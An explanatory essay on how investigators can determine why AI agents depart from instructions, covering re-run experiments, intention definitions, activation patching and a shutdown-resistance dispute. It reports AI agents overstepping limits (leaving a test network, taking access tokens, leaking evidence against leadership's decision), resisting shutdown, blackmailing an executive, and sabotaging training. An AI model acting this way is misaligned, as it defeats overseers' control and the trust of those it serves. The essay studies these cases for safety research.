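# Verifying why an AI system acted as it did, and detecting departures from its instructions

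## Why the reason for a departure matters, and why learned systems do not show it

AI agents are language models that can use tools to read files, run commands, send messages and fill in forms. People direct them with instructions in ordinary language. An action that breaks those instructions is a departure, whatever its cause. Anyone who has to respond to a departure, such as the developer, the customer or an outside investigator, will want to know its causal reason. This is the belief, aim or feature of the situation that, had it been different, would have changed the action. Reading a log is often enough to establish that an agent departed from its instructions, but establishing why is much harder because a learned system contains no written rule that anyone could consult.

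Suppose a company asks an agent to test the security of a copy of its billing system, and instructs it to stay inside the test network where the copy runs. Somebody has left one connection to the outside open. The agent finds it, reaches a server beyond the test network and copies a configuration file. The log records every command with its time and address, so nobody disputes what the agent did. But at least five explanations for why it did this fit the log, and they require different repairs.

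Perhaps the agent misread the instruction. "The test network" might mean the machines on a certain list, or every machine the agent can reach from where it starts, and an agent that took the wider meaning believed it was obeying. In that case, the company should specify the address range. A similar failure occurs when the agent reads the instruction correctly but is wrong about the situation. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Clearer orders would not have prevented this. Sometimes people give the agent false information. In the incidents behind Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026),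 Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

The agent may also have understood the instruction and judged that it did not apply. Developers deliberately build in this kind of judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's own rules down through those of developers and users. A model should set aside an instruction if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, is superseded by a later message of the same rank, or looks like a mistake. If the company using the agent first wrote "stay inside the test network" and later "get whatever configuration files you need", the agent might have treated the later message as lifting the earlier restriction. The remedy is to settle which instruction takes priority and to put the boundary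 at a rank that later messages cannot override.

The agent may also have had no other way to finish. If it needed the configuration file and the only copy was out of bounds, it had to stop or break the rule. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes an instance in which Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the location of a photograph. It could click through a local government's property map only to a limited extent, so it took access tokens from the website's settings file and queried the server directly. Rewriting the rule would do little here, because such an agent may already understand it. Its developers have to train it to stop and report that it is stuck, and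 whoever sets the task can check beforehand that it can be done within the rules.

An agent that put some other aim first is more worrying. It may have been aiming for a high score on the exercise and gone looking for the answers. The model would bring the same aim to other jobs, so the company would have to restrict what the agent can reach, watch it more closely and ask the developer to change the model. A stricter instruction might only show the agent what it had to get around.

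Last, the agent may have objected on principle. It may have found signs in the billing system that the company was overcharging its customers, and gone outside to collect proof. A clearer list of addresses would not prevent this, since the agent understood the instruction, could have complied and chose not to. Somebody has to decide whether the model should have that latitude and how it can legitimately raise a concern. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

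Published classifications do not always keep these cases apart. The Model Spec's "misaligned goals" category covers a model with the wrong objective, a model that misunderstood the task (a user asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes the files), and a model that a third party has tricked. Mistakes in carrying out a task the model understood go under a separate heading. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, accepts the scheme as reasonable but calls misaligned goals "a bit of a super-category" that could use subdivision. The proposed mitigations support the case for subdividing it. OpenAI wants the model to follow the order of authority, consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions. These measures are sensible against misunderstanding, but an agent that knows what the user wants and prefers something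 else has nothing to clarify.

### The simulated chief executive

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simulation that produced what looks very like an objection on principle. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional team at Anthropic as an assistant called Atlas, with instructions to be helpful and honest and to do the right thing even when that was hard. Another AI model played all the colleagues, following a script the researchers had written. In the story, Anthropic was about to announce that a new model resisted a known attack at 150 "shots", meaning that it still refused a harmful request when the prompt contained 150 examples of compliance with such requests. Atlas found an older test in which the same model had given way at 15 shots.

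Atlas raised the matter with the evaluations lead, then the team lead, then the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) revealed that this reply came from a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose name appeared only in the transcripts. Atlas answered that it respected the decision. Then the fictional model launched, the evaluations lead resigned and the old results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. AI assistants could read a channel shared with other laboratories but could not post there, so Atlas turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her a link to the evidence, told her more than once that she didn't have to act, offered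 her every document if she did, and drafted the innocuous-looking question that she finally posted for the outside researchers.

Misreading is a poor explanation, since Atlas had explicitly acknowledged the decision. Whether it did wrong is less clear. Lynch told the Bureau that even with ethical motives this was "clearly an example of AI out of control", and asked who was accountable for it. Yet within the story Atlas's concern was legitimate, and the company was about to mislead the public about a safety test. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should conduct itself, offers support for both views, as Lynch and colleagues acknowledge. It counts concealing material risks from the public among illegitimate uses of power, and it allows Claude to be a conscientious objector towards those. It also directs Claude to the most cautious action available, such as raising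 concerns or declining to continue. Lynch and colleagues consider it reasonable that Atlas refused the evaluations lead's early request to move the older results into a personal archive, but they object to what it did after leadership had ruled. A developer that treated the whole episode as disobedience and trained against it might remove the early refusal as well as the leak.

The case has limits as evidence. Maury Shenk, who heads an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. The script partly answers this objection because it barred the simulated colleagues from suggesting going outside, but the audit team and the shared channel were plainly visible. Lynch and colleagues also ran the scenario 20 times on each of thirteen models. A model itself sent confidential material out in nine of the 260 runs, three of them by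 Claude Opus 4.7 and none by Opus 4.5. The count excludes coaching like Jenny received, which the researchers could not reliably measure automatically. An agent that had recognised a whistleblowing story and played the expected part could also have left much the same transcript as one with a real objection. The researchers chose transcripts in which the model did not write that it suspected a test, but they acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out such suspicion.

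Lynch and colleagues conclude that a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. An investigator would like to tell the two apart by looking inside the model for the rule it followed.

### What there is to find inside a model

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rule. A line of code compares each address with a list and refuses the connection if the address is missing, and after an incident an engineer can find that line and check whether it ran. Nobody writes such a line in a language model. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that start out random. During training a computer feeds the function a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error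 smaller. In its simplest form, the step is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the current weights, L for the error, ∇L for the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and η for the size of the step. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, then train the model further on examples and scores for good conduct, obedience to instructions included. The upshot, for Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

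So no single line of code contains the tendency to stay inside a test network. The tendency depends on weights that are also used to translate French and draft invoices. Barez and colleagues explain in their survey that even a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. More important for investigators, they add that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. One agent may stay inside the network because it takes the boundary into account, and another because it has never needed anything outside. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching them until a file they need is missing from the network.

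A model's weights stay fixed while it handles a job, but its activations change. Activations, also called internal activity, are the numbers the model computes as it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. If the agent in the test network took the boundary to be lifted, its activations around the moment it opened the connection should contain some trace of that. The developer can record and alter these numbers, and Barez and colleagues note that scientists have no such ready access to the biological brain. The model is still opaque even to the developer, mainly because the numbers come without labels to show what they represent.

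Many models also write out their working before they act or answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the model's stated reasoning, as is any explanation the model gives when asked why it acted. The chain of thought feeds back into the model and can influence what it does next. But the model produces it with the same weights as any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that it includes the factors that caused the action. Stated reasoning that does include them is called faithful. Outsiders often cannot see the full chain of thought. According to the Model Spec, OpenAI hides the chain of thought of some models from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may include content that conflicts with the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. The transcripts that Lynch and colleagues published also give only a summary of the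 model's reasoning.

What an investigator can examine depends on their access to the model. Black-box access only lets them query it, and is usually all that a company renting an agent over the internet has. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's weights and activations. The developer has this access, and outsiders get it if the developer grants it or publishes the weights. Black-box tests are quick, need few resources and can provide partial evidence of a reason. For example, the company could place the configuration file inside the test network, run the agent again and see whether it still leaves. Barez and colleagues think investigators need to look inside the model to detect intentions that its outputs conceal, and to give assurances that must hold beyond the situations tested. They also warn that this analysis is resource-intensive and often identifies only one of several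 mechanisms at work.

### Departure, cause and training

People arguing about an incident tend to conflate three questions: whether the agent departed from its instructions, what caused the act at the time, and what in training had made the model inclined to act for that kind of reason.

An agent's conduct, meaning its outputs, tool calls and their effects, is strong evidence of whether it departed from its instructions, but someone still has to interpret those instructions. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on webpages. Search Engine Journal reports that its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model plainly should not have sent the tip, but whether it broke an instruction is open to dispute.

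The difference between an action's immediate cause and its cause in training is easiest to see in an older test. Claude found messages suggesting that executives planned to replace or deactivate it, and it threatened to expose personal information about one of them. The prospect of deactivation may have been the immediate cause. For the cause in training, NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* reports that Anthropic points to the mass of internet text that portrays AI systems as manipulative and desperate to stay switched on. The company retrained its models on ethical-advice exercises and stories about cooperative AI, and the rate of blackmail fell from about 96% in certain scenarios to about 3%. This is good evidence that training can suppress the behaviour in those scenarios, but weaker evidence about where the disposition came from, because the new training might have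 worked whatever the origin.

A causal reason also differs from a justification offered afterwards. If asked why it left the test network, the agent may answer that it could not complete the security test without the configuration file. That may be true, and even a fair defence, but it is the causal reason only if the agent would have stayed had the file been inside the network, which takes an experiment to check. An agent may also use a later explanation to pursue a goal. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run to which it objected, and the project lead caught it. Gemini planned to confess. Its written reasoning, which may not be reliable evidence of its motives, described the confession as a way to trigger an investigation that would stop the project.

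## What it takes to verify that a reason caused an action

An agent can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed this out about people in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the 1963 essay that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). One of his examples is a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it, so he has a reason to raise it, but he may have been waving to a friend. The need to signal explains the action only if he raised his arm because of it, and Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. Many philosophers at the time thought instead that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, not by causing it.

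For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The agent that left the test network, for example, might have wanted to finish the security test and believed that the configuration file would let it do so. Davidson also held that a reason explains an action only under a particular description. In his example, he flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is one act, but he had no reason to alert the prowler. The agent's fetching the file and breaking the instruction were also one act, so an investigator who finds out why it fetched the file has not yet shown that it wanted to break the instruction.

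Philosophers still argue about whether human reasons are causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, describes the causal view as the consensus since 1963 but thinks Davidson's argument for it is faulty, because his opponents have found other ways to explain the "because" in sentences like "she left because she was tired". Capraru defends the view on different grounds: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons had no effect on them. Investigators of AI agents can set most of this dispute aside, because they want to know what would have changed the action, and they can restart an agent from the same point hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person.

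### Adding and removing a reason

In a re-run experiment, investigators restart the agent from a point in its record, edit something, and see whether it still acts as it did. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions, and the investigators have to compare frequencies:

effect of a reason = P(action | do(reason present)) − P(action | do(reason absent))

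The "do" means that the experimenter sets the reason instead of waiting for it to occur. If the company only compared past runs in which the agent thought it had permission with runs in which it did not, the first group might also have had vaguer instructions or harder tasks, and the comparison would not separate their effects from the effect of the belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an intervention more formally in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They represent the world as a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of others. To intervene on a variable, the experimenter replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

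Suppose the company re-runs the test-network incident 100 times in each of three conditions. In the first, it changes nothing. In the second, it deletes anything that suggested permission and states the boundary explicitly, to remove the system's belief that the action is permitted. In the third, it puts a copy of the configuration file inside the network so that the task can be solved there. The figures are fictional.

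| Condition (fictional figures) | Runs that left | Drop from baseline | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record unchanged (baseline) | 80 of 100 | | |
| Belief "this is permitted" removed | 76 of 100 | 4 points | −7 to 15 points |
| Task solvable inside the network | 12 of 100 | 68 points | 58 to 78 points |

The intervals use the standard error of a difference between two proportions, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). For the belief, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.76 × 0.24/100), or about 0.059, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±11 points. For the solvable task, the standard error is about 0.052 and the margin is ±10 points.

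The company can conclude from the third condition that the lack of a permitted way to finish caused most of the departures in this set-up. The second condition supports only the much weaker conclusion that removing the belief probably did not cut departures by more than about 15 points. It may have cut them a little or not at all. If the true difference is 4 points, the company would need roughly 820 runs per condition for the interval to exclude zero.

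These are averages, whereas the company wants to explain a single incident. A factor is necessary for an action if the action would not have happened without it, and sufficient if its presence is enough to cause the action. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the factor, but the frequencies limit how often it could have been necessary or sufficient. If we take them at face value, at most 12 of the 80 baseline departures would have happened even with the file inside, so the blocked task was necessary for at least 68 of them, or 85%. With the file inside, the agent stayed in the network in 88 of 100 runs, and blocking the task would have turned at least 68 of those (77%) into departures. A blocked task is not always sufficient, since the agent stayed in 20 baseline runs where the task was also blocked.

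The belief was necessary for at least 4 of the 80 departures and at most 24, a wider range than the 4-point average suggests. For the figure to be 24, removing the belief must have prevented 24 departures and caused 20 in runs that would otherwise have had none. That seems far-fetched, but ruling it out requires an argument beyond the average itself.

The belief could also have mattered in another way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a familiar puzzle in which Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw his if she doesn't. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. The definition of causation they use, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, handles this case by considering what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown and Billy had still not thrown, as he actually didn't.

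The agent may have left because it believed it was allowed to, but would have broken the rule had it believed otherwise. Its willingness to break the rule would then be a backup cause, so removing the belief would change almost nothing, even though the original departure was an honest mistake. The company can infer from the 76 runs that clearer rules will not keep this agent inside. To find out whether the agent knowingly broke the rule the first time, investigators would have to remove the belief and also suppress the agent's willingness to break the rule, and they cannot suppress that willingness by editing the record.

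A factor can also cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. Speaks's notes on Davidson's essay, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004), quote a later example of Davidson's in which a climber holds another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The want and the belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson therefore claimed only that a reason must be a cause, and left open what it takes to cause an action "in the right way". Something similar could happen with a language model. If a prohibition contains the forbidden address, the model might type that address simply because it appears in the preceding text. Deleting the prohibition would then prevent the departure, but nobody would say that the model typed the address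 in order to defy the prohibition.

### Formal definitions of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define more exactly what an agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from an agent that assigns probabilities and numerical values, or utilities, to the possible outcomes of its actions. Under their definition, the agent intended an action if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to turn out better. Defining when it intended a particular outcome is harder, since many actions have side effects.

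Their idea is to hold the outcome fixed and ask whether the agent would still act. Suppose the agent values the configuration file at 10 and the trouble of leaving the network at -2. Leaving and getting the file is then worth 8, and staying without it is worth 0. If the agent were to get the file either way, staying would be worth 10, so it would stay. It therefore left in order to affect whether it got the file. Suppose that leaving also sets off an alarm, which the agent doesn't care about. If the alarm were going to ring anyway, leaving would still be worth 8 and staying 0, so the agent would still leave, which makes the alarm a side effect.

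An agent intends to bring about an outcome when three conditions hold: it acted to affect the variable in question, it thought the outcome possible, and it thought no other possible value of that variable better. The last condition is why a doctor whose patient dies after a risky cancer operation did not intend the death. The doctor acted to affect whether the patient lived, but thought survival was the better outcome.

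When an agent has several motives, testing them one at a time can miss them all. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and either death would be motive enough. If one victim were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so testing each death separately would suggest that he intended neither. Their definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if certain to happen anyway, would leave the agent with no motive to act. Investigators likewise need to remove candidate reasons in combination. Five candidates make 31 combinations, counting each reason alone, so 100 re-runs of each would take 3,100 runs.

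The answer can also depend on which alternative investigators compare the action with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. In the test-network case, the company should say whether it is comparing the departure with stopping to report the problem or with some other alternative, such as guessing what the file contains.

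Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep this approach but find a fault in the condition that no other outcome be better. They imagine a video app that earns its reward when a user keeps watching. It can show the user what they like or something addictive. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app but one that it cannot influence. The 2018 definition implies that the app intends the user to "watch" only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent was trying to bring them about. In their definition, an agent that follows a policy π intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if there is some alternative policy π̂ such that

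E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y held in W at the values π would give]

and no smaller Y or W would do. Here E[U] is the utility the agent expects. In words, once the agent has what it was after, some other course is at least as good. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can only intend outcomes that it believes it can influence.

Nobody can read a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behavior. It tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still continued to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to reach the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change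 course. They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

Putting the configuration file inside the test network is a test of the same kind. With these invented figures, it shows that the agent wanted the file, but not why. To find out why, the company could leave the file outside the network and tell the agent that the exercise has already received full marks. An agent that wanted the score should then stay in the network, while one that wanted to complete the security test should still leave.

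Such an edit can change more than the outcome it is meant to settle. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did so. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional after all. The behavioural definition matches the one based on utilities only for an agent that makes the best choice under every intervention and changes its action only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues think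 GPT-4 arguably comes close, but say it is unclear how far this holds for language models.

### Matching an explanation to the network

Editing the record cannot distinguish an agent that left thinking it had permission from one that would have left anyway, because both leave. With white-box access, investigators can intervene on the model's activations instead. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method for this, called causal abstraction, in a series of papers that includes *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Investigators write down a simple causal model of how they think the network reaches its output and match each variable to a part of the network. They then run the network on one input (the base), replace the activations in one part with those from another input (the source), and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.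 Researchers use the same kind of swap in activation patching on large models.

Suppose a toy agent is told whether the file is missing from the test network and whether a message has lifted the boundary. It leaves the test network only if both are true. Investigators hypothesize that part A of the agent's neural network records the first fact, part B records the second, and the output combines them. The agent's behaviour fits this hypothesis on all four possible inputs.

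The investigators then choose two inputs. The boundary has been lifted in both, but the file is missing in the base input and present in the source input. They run the base input but overwrite part B with its activations from the source. If B records only whether the boundary has been lifted, the agent should still leave. Instead, it stays. In this toy network, B records whether the file is missing and the boundary has also been lifted, and the agent leaves only if A and B are both on. The network therefore gives the right output on every ordinary input even though the investigators were wrong about what B records.

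With four bases, four sources and two parts there are 32 possible swaps. The hypothesis gets four wrong, so the score, which researchers call interchange intervention accuracy, is

28 correct predictions / 32 swaps = 87.5%

Geiger and colleagues give a similar example in the 2021 paper, of a network that gets all four of its inputs right but scores 81.25% because six swaps go wrong. A score of 100% means that the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and a lower score means that it is an approximate one. Complex networks rarely score 100%. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the higher the score, the more justified researchers are in reasoning about the simple model in place of the network. The score also depends on which swaps are included. *Causal Abstraction* (2023)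 points out that if the base and source are always the same input, the score amounts to ordinary accuracy. Eight of the toy agent's 32 swaps are of this kind, and without them the score falls to 20 out of 24, or 83%.

In a real model, a concept seldom occupies a distinct part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), also from Geiger's group, introduced an automated search for directions in activation space that behave like the variables in the simple model. Each direction can involve many neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

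### When several explanations pass

Different explanations of the same network can each achieve a perfect swap score, which makes such a score less reassuring. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first searched for circuits, which are subsets of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what the neurons in each were computing. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be running. Both algorithms achieved perfect swap scores, in a total of 159 placements.

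When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations further. But the researchers argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects larger models to have only one explanation has to show that they do.

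Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic difficulty with the map that matches the network to the simple model. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in non-linear ways. Yet Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the activations and assign whatever values the algorithm needs, so the match reveals nothing about the network.

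They showed that this happens in practice with untrained language models. The task was to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. An untrained model cannot do this task, but with a flexible enough map it scored 100% on the swap test for an algorithm that can.

Restricting investigators to linear maps blocks this result, but it assumes that models store information linearly, which may be false for the concept under investigation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way yet to decide how flexible the maps should be. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so looking for the simplest map that works may be more informative than checking whether any map works.

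Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They recount a dispute in which critics argued that swapping activations can switch on dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism at work. Defenders of the method answered, among other things, that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the departures to stop, but not for an investigator who has to say why the agent departed from its instructions, because a pathway that was dormant at the time did not cause the incident. Méloux and colleagues also point out that choosing the explanation with the fewest parts does not settle which one is correct, since there is little reason to reject a quite different explanation for having one more neuron.

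These results weaken some claims less than others. Many of the rival explanations differ only in where in the network a computation happens. If the agent left because the file was missing in every explanation that survives testing, the company can act on that without knowing which neurons were involved. The ambiguity matters when one surviving explanation is that the agent relied on permission and another is that it ignored the rule.

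### Standards for a verified reason

A proposed reason should predict what the agent will do in cases that were not used to find it. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for claims about the insides of models to be falsifiable and reproducible, and stating predictions in advance is a simple way to make them so. If the blocked task is the reason, giving the agent an approved way to request the file should reduce departures to about 12 in 100, and corrupting the copy inside the network should raise them back towards 80. The most useful new cases are those for which the remaining explanations predict different behavior. Two explanations that make the same predictions for all 300 of the company's re-runs may make different ones when the agent gets a different job.

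The change also has to be specific to the proposed reason. The company should repeat the third condition with an irrelevant file of about the same length in place of the configuration file. If departures still fell to 12, the agent may have been busy reading and never come across the open connection. To test a belief, investigators need evidence that their edit removed it and left the agent's other beliefs alone, and the C-4 test had trouble showing this. Overwriting activations with random numbers would also stop the agent from leaving, because it would stop the agent from doing anything, so investigators who edit activations should check that the agent can still do the rest of the job.

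Finally, a result needs a baseline. For re-runs, the baseline is the unchanged record. Without it, 76 departures in 100 would look like strong evidence that the agent was defying a rule it had understood. When investigators test how well an explanation matches a network, they should also report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network, and how well a trivial explanation does on the trained one. For example, the hypothesis about parts A and B of the toy agent scored 87.5%, but the agent left in only four of the 32 swaps, so the trivial explanation that it never leaves would have scored the same.

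## What conduct can show on its own

Swapping activations requires white-box access, which few people outside the developer have. A customer, a regulator or a journalist usually has only a record of what the agent did and, with luck, the chance to run it again. That is still a good deal of evidence, and it covers the conduct that does the harm. The agent in the test network caused trouble by copying a file from a server it should not have accessed. The company would have had nothing to clean up if the agent had wanted to leave the network but never did.

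Other people can also check this kind of evidence. Anyone with the log can count the departures, and anyone who can query the model can repeat the test, whereas outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for a claim about activations. For some claims, this evidence is enough. Even *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which criticizes the reliance on such tests, counts them as sufficient for limits on bias or fragility and for the presence of a capability. A company can check a random sample of invoices to find out whether an agent misfiles more than 2% of them, and a single successful break-in is enough to show that an agent can break into a server.

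A system that detects actions also doesn't need a theory of what the agent wants. For example, an alarm on every connection outside the test network goes off whether the agent misread its instructions or was looking for the answers. Researchers who work on "AI control" build on this by designing the permissions and checks around a model so that the risk stays tolerable even if the model's aims are bad.

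Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, apply the idea to observers with no access to the developer. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, and listed twelve observable traces of an AI system escaping human control, such as chat logs that users post online and unexpected connections between servers. Their interviewees had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most advanced models. Among signs in a system's behaviour, they favoured doing far more than the task requires and using very sophisticated methods for a trivial objective. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, belong to companies.

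A system's conduct is also evidence of why it acted as it did, if somebody varies the circumstances. The re-run experiments in the previous section used only this method. The clearest example of what it can and cannot establish is a 2025 argument over models that resisted being switched off.

### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a set of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. It could prevent this by editing or disabling the shutdown script. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported that o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, did so in 79 of the first 100 runs.

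In that version, nobody had told the models to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted in either version.

Commenters replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down cannot finish the problems it was also told to finish. Schlatter and colleagues therefore wrote four clearer prompts, the strongest of which said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". The models disobeyed more often when the instruction came from the developer than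 when it came from the user, although OpenAI trains them to give developers' instructions priority over users'.

The Palisade team also looked for a survival motive. When they told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. The team thought the models probably took this for fiction, and said they could not tell for certain why the models resisted.

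Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, then built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of it. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next task, which triggered the shutdown.

| What the model learned about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the notice appeared | 7% |
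| In advance: a notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| In advance: complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Most of the failures were fairly mild. With no advance instruction, the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the script. With the ordinary instruction, the 16% of runs that failed included some attempts to rename the script or remove its permission to run. The number of departures also depends on how a study defines them. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which helps to explain why Gemini had a perfect record in its study but complied in 84% of runs in the other.

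The DeepMind researchers based the third version on the model's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. Once the instructions specified which order took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in samples of 500 runs. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

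Palisade replied in part that an instruction giving shutdown precedence over everything else had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested. The DeepMind team had tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their environment and agreed that these worked less well than their own. Palisade also denied having claimed a survival drive, and said that both sides now trace most of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* attributes this to training that seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar result with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

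A commenter on Palisade's post tested a more specific idea, that reasoning models act as if they will be graded because developers train them on automatically scored problems. The commenter rewrote the instructions as scoring rules under which, after a shutdown notice, only shutting down earned points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. When the commenter added a line much like the "never run again" warning, no model avoided shutdown more than twice. The commenter had tuned the wording on two of these models, so the figures probably overstate its effect, but they are more consistent with models trying to score well than with models trying to survive.

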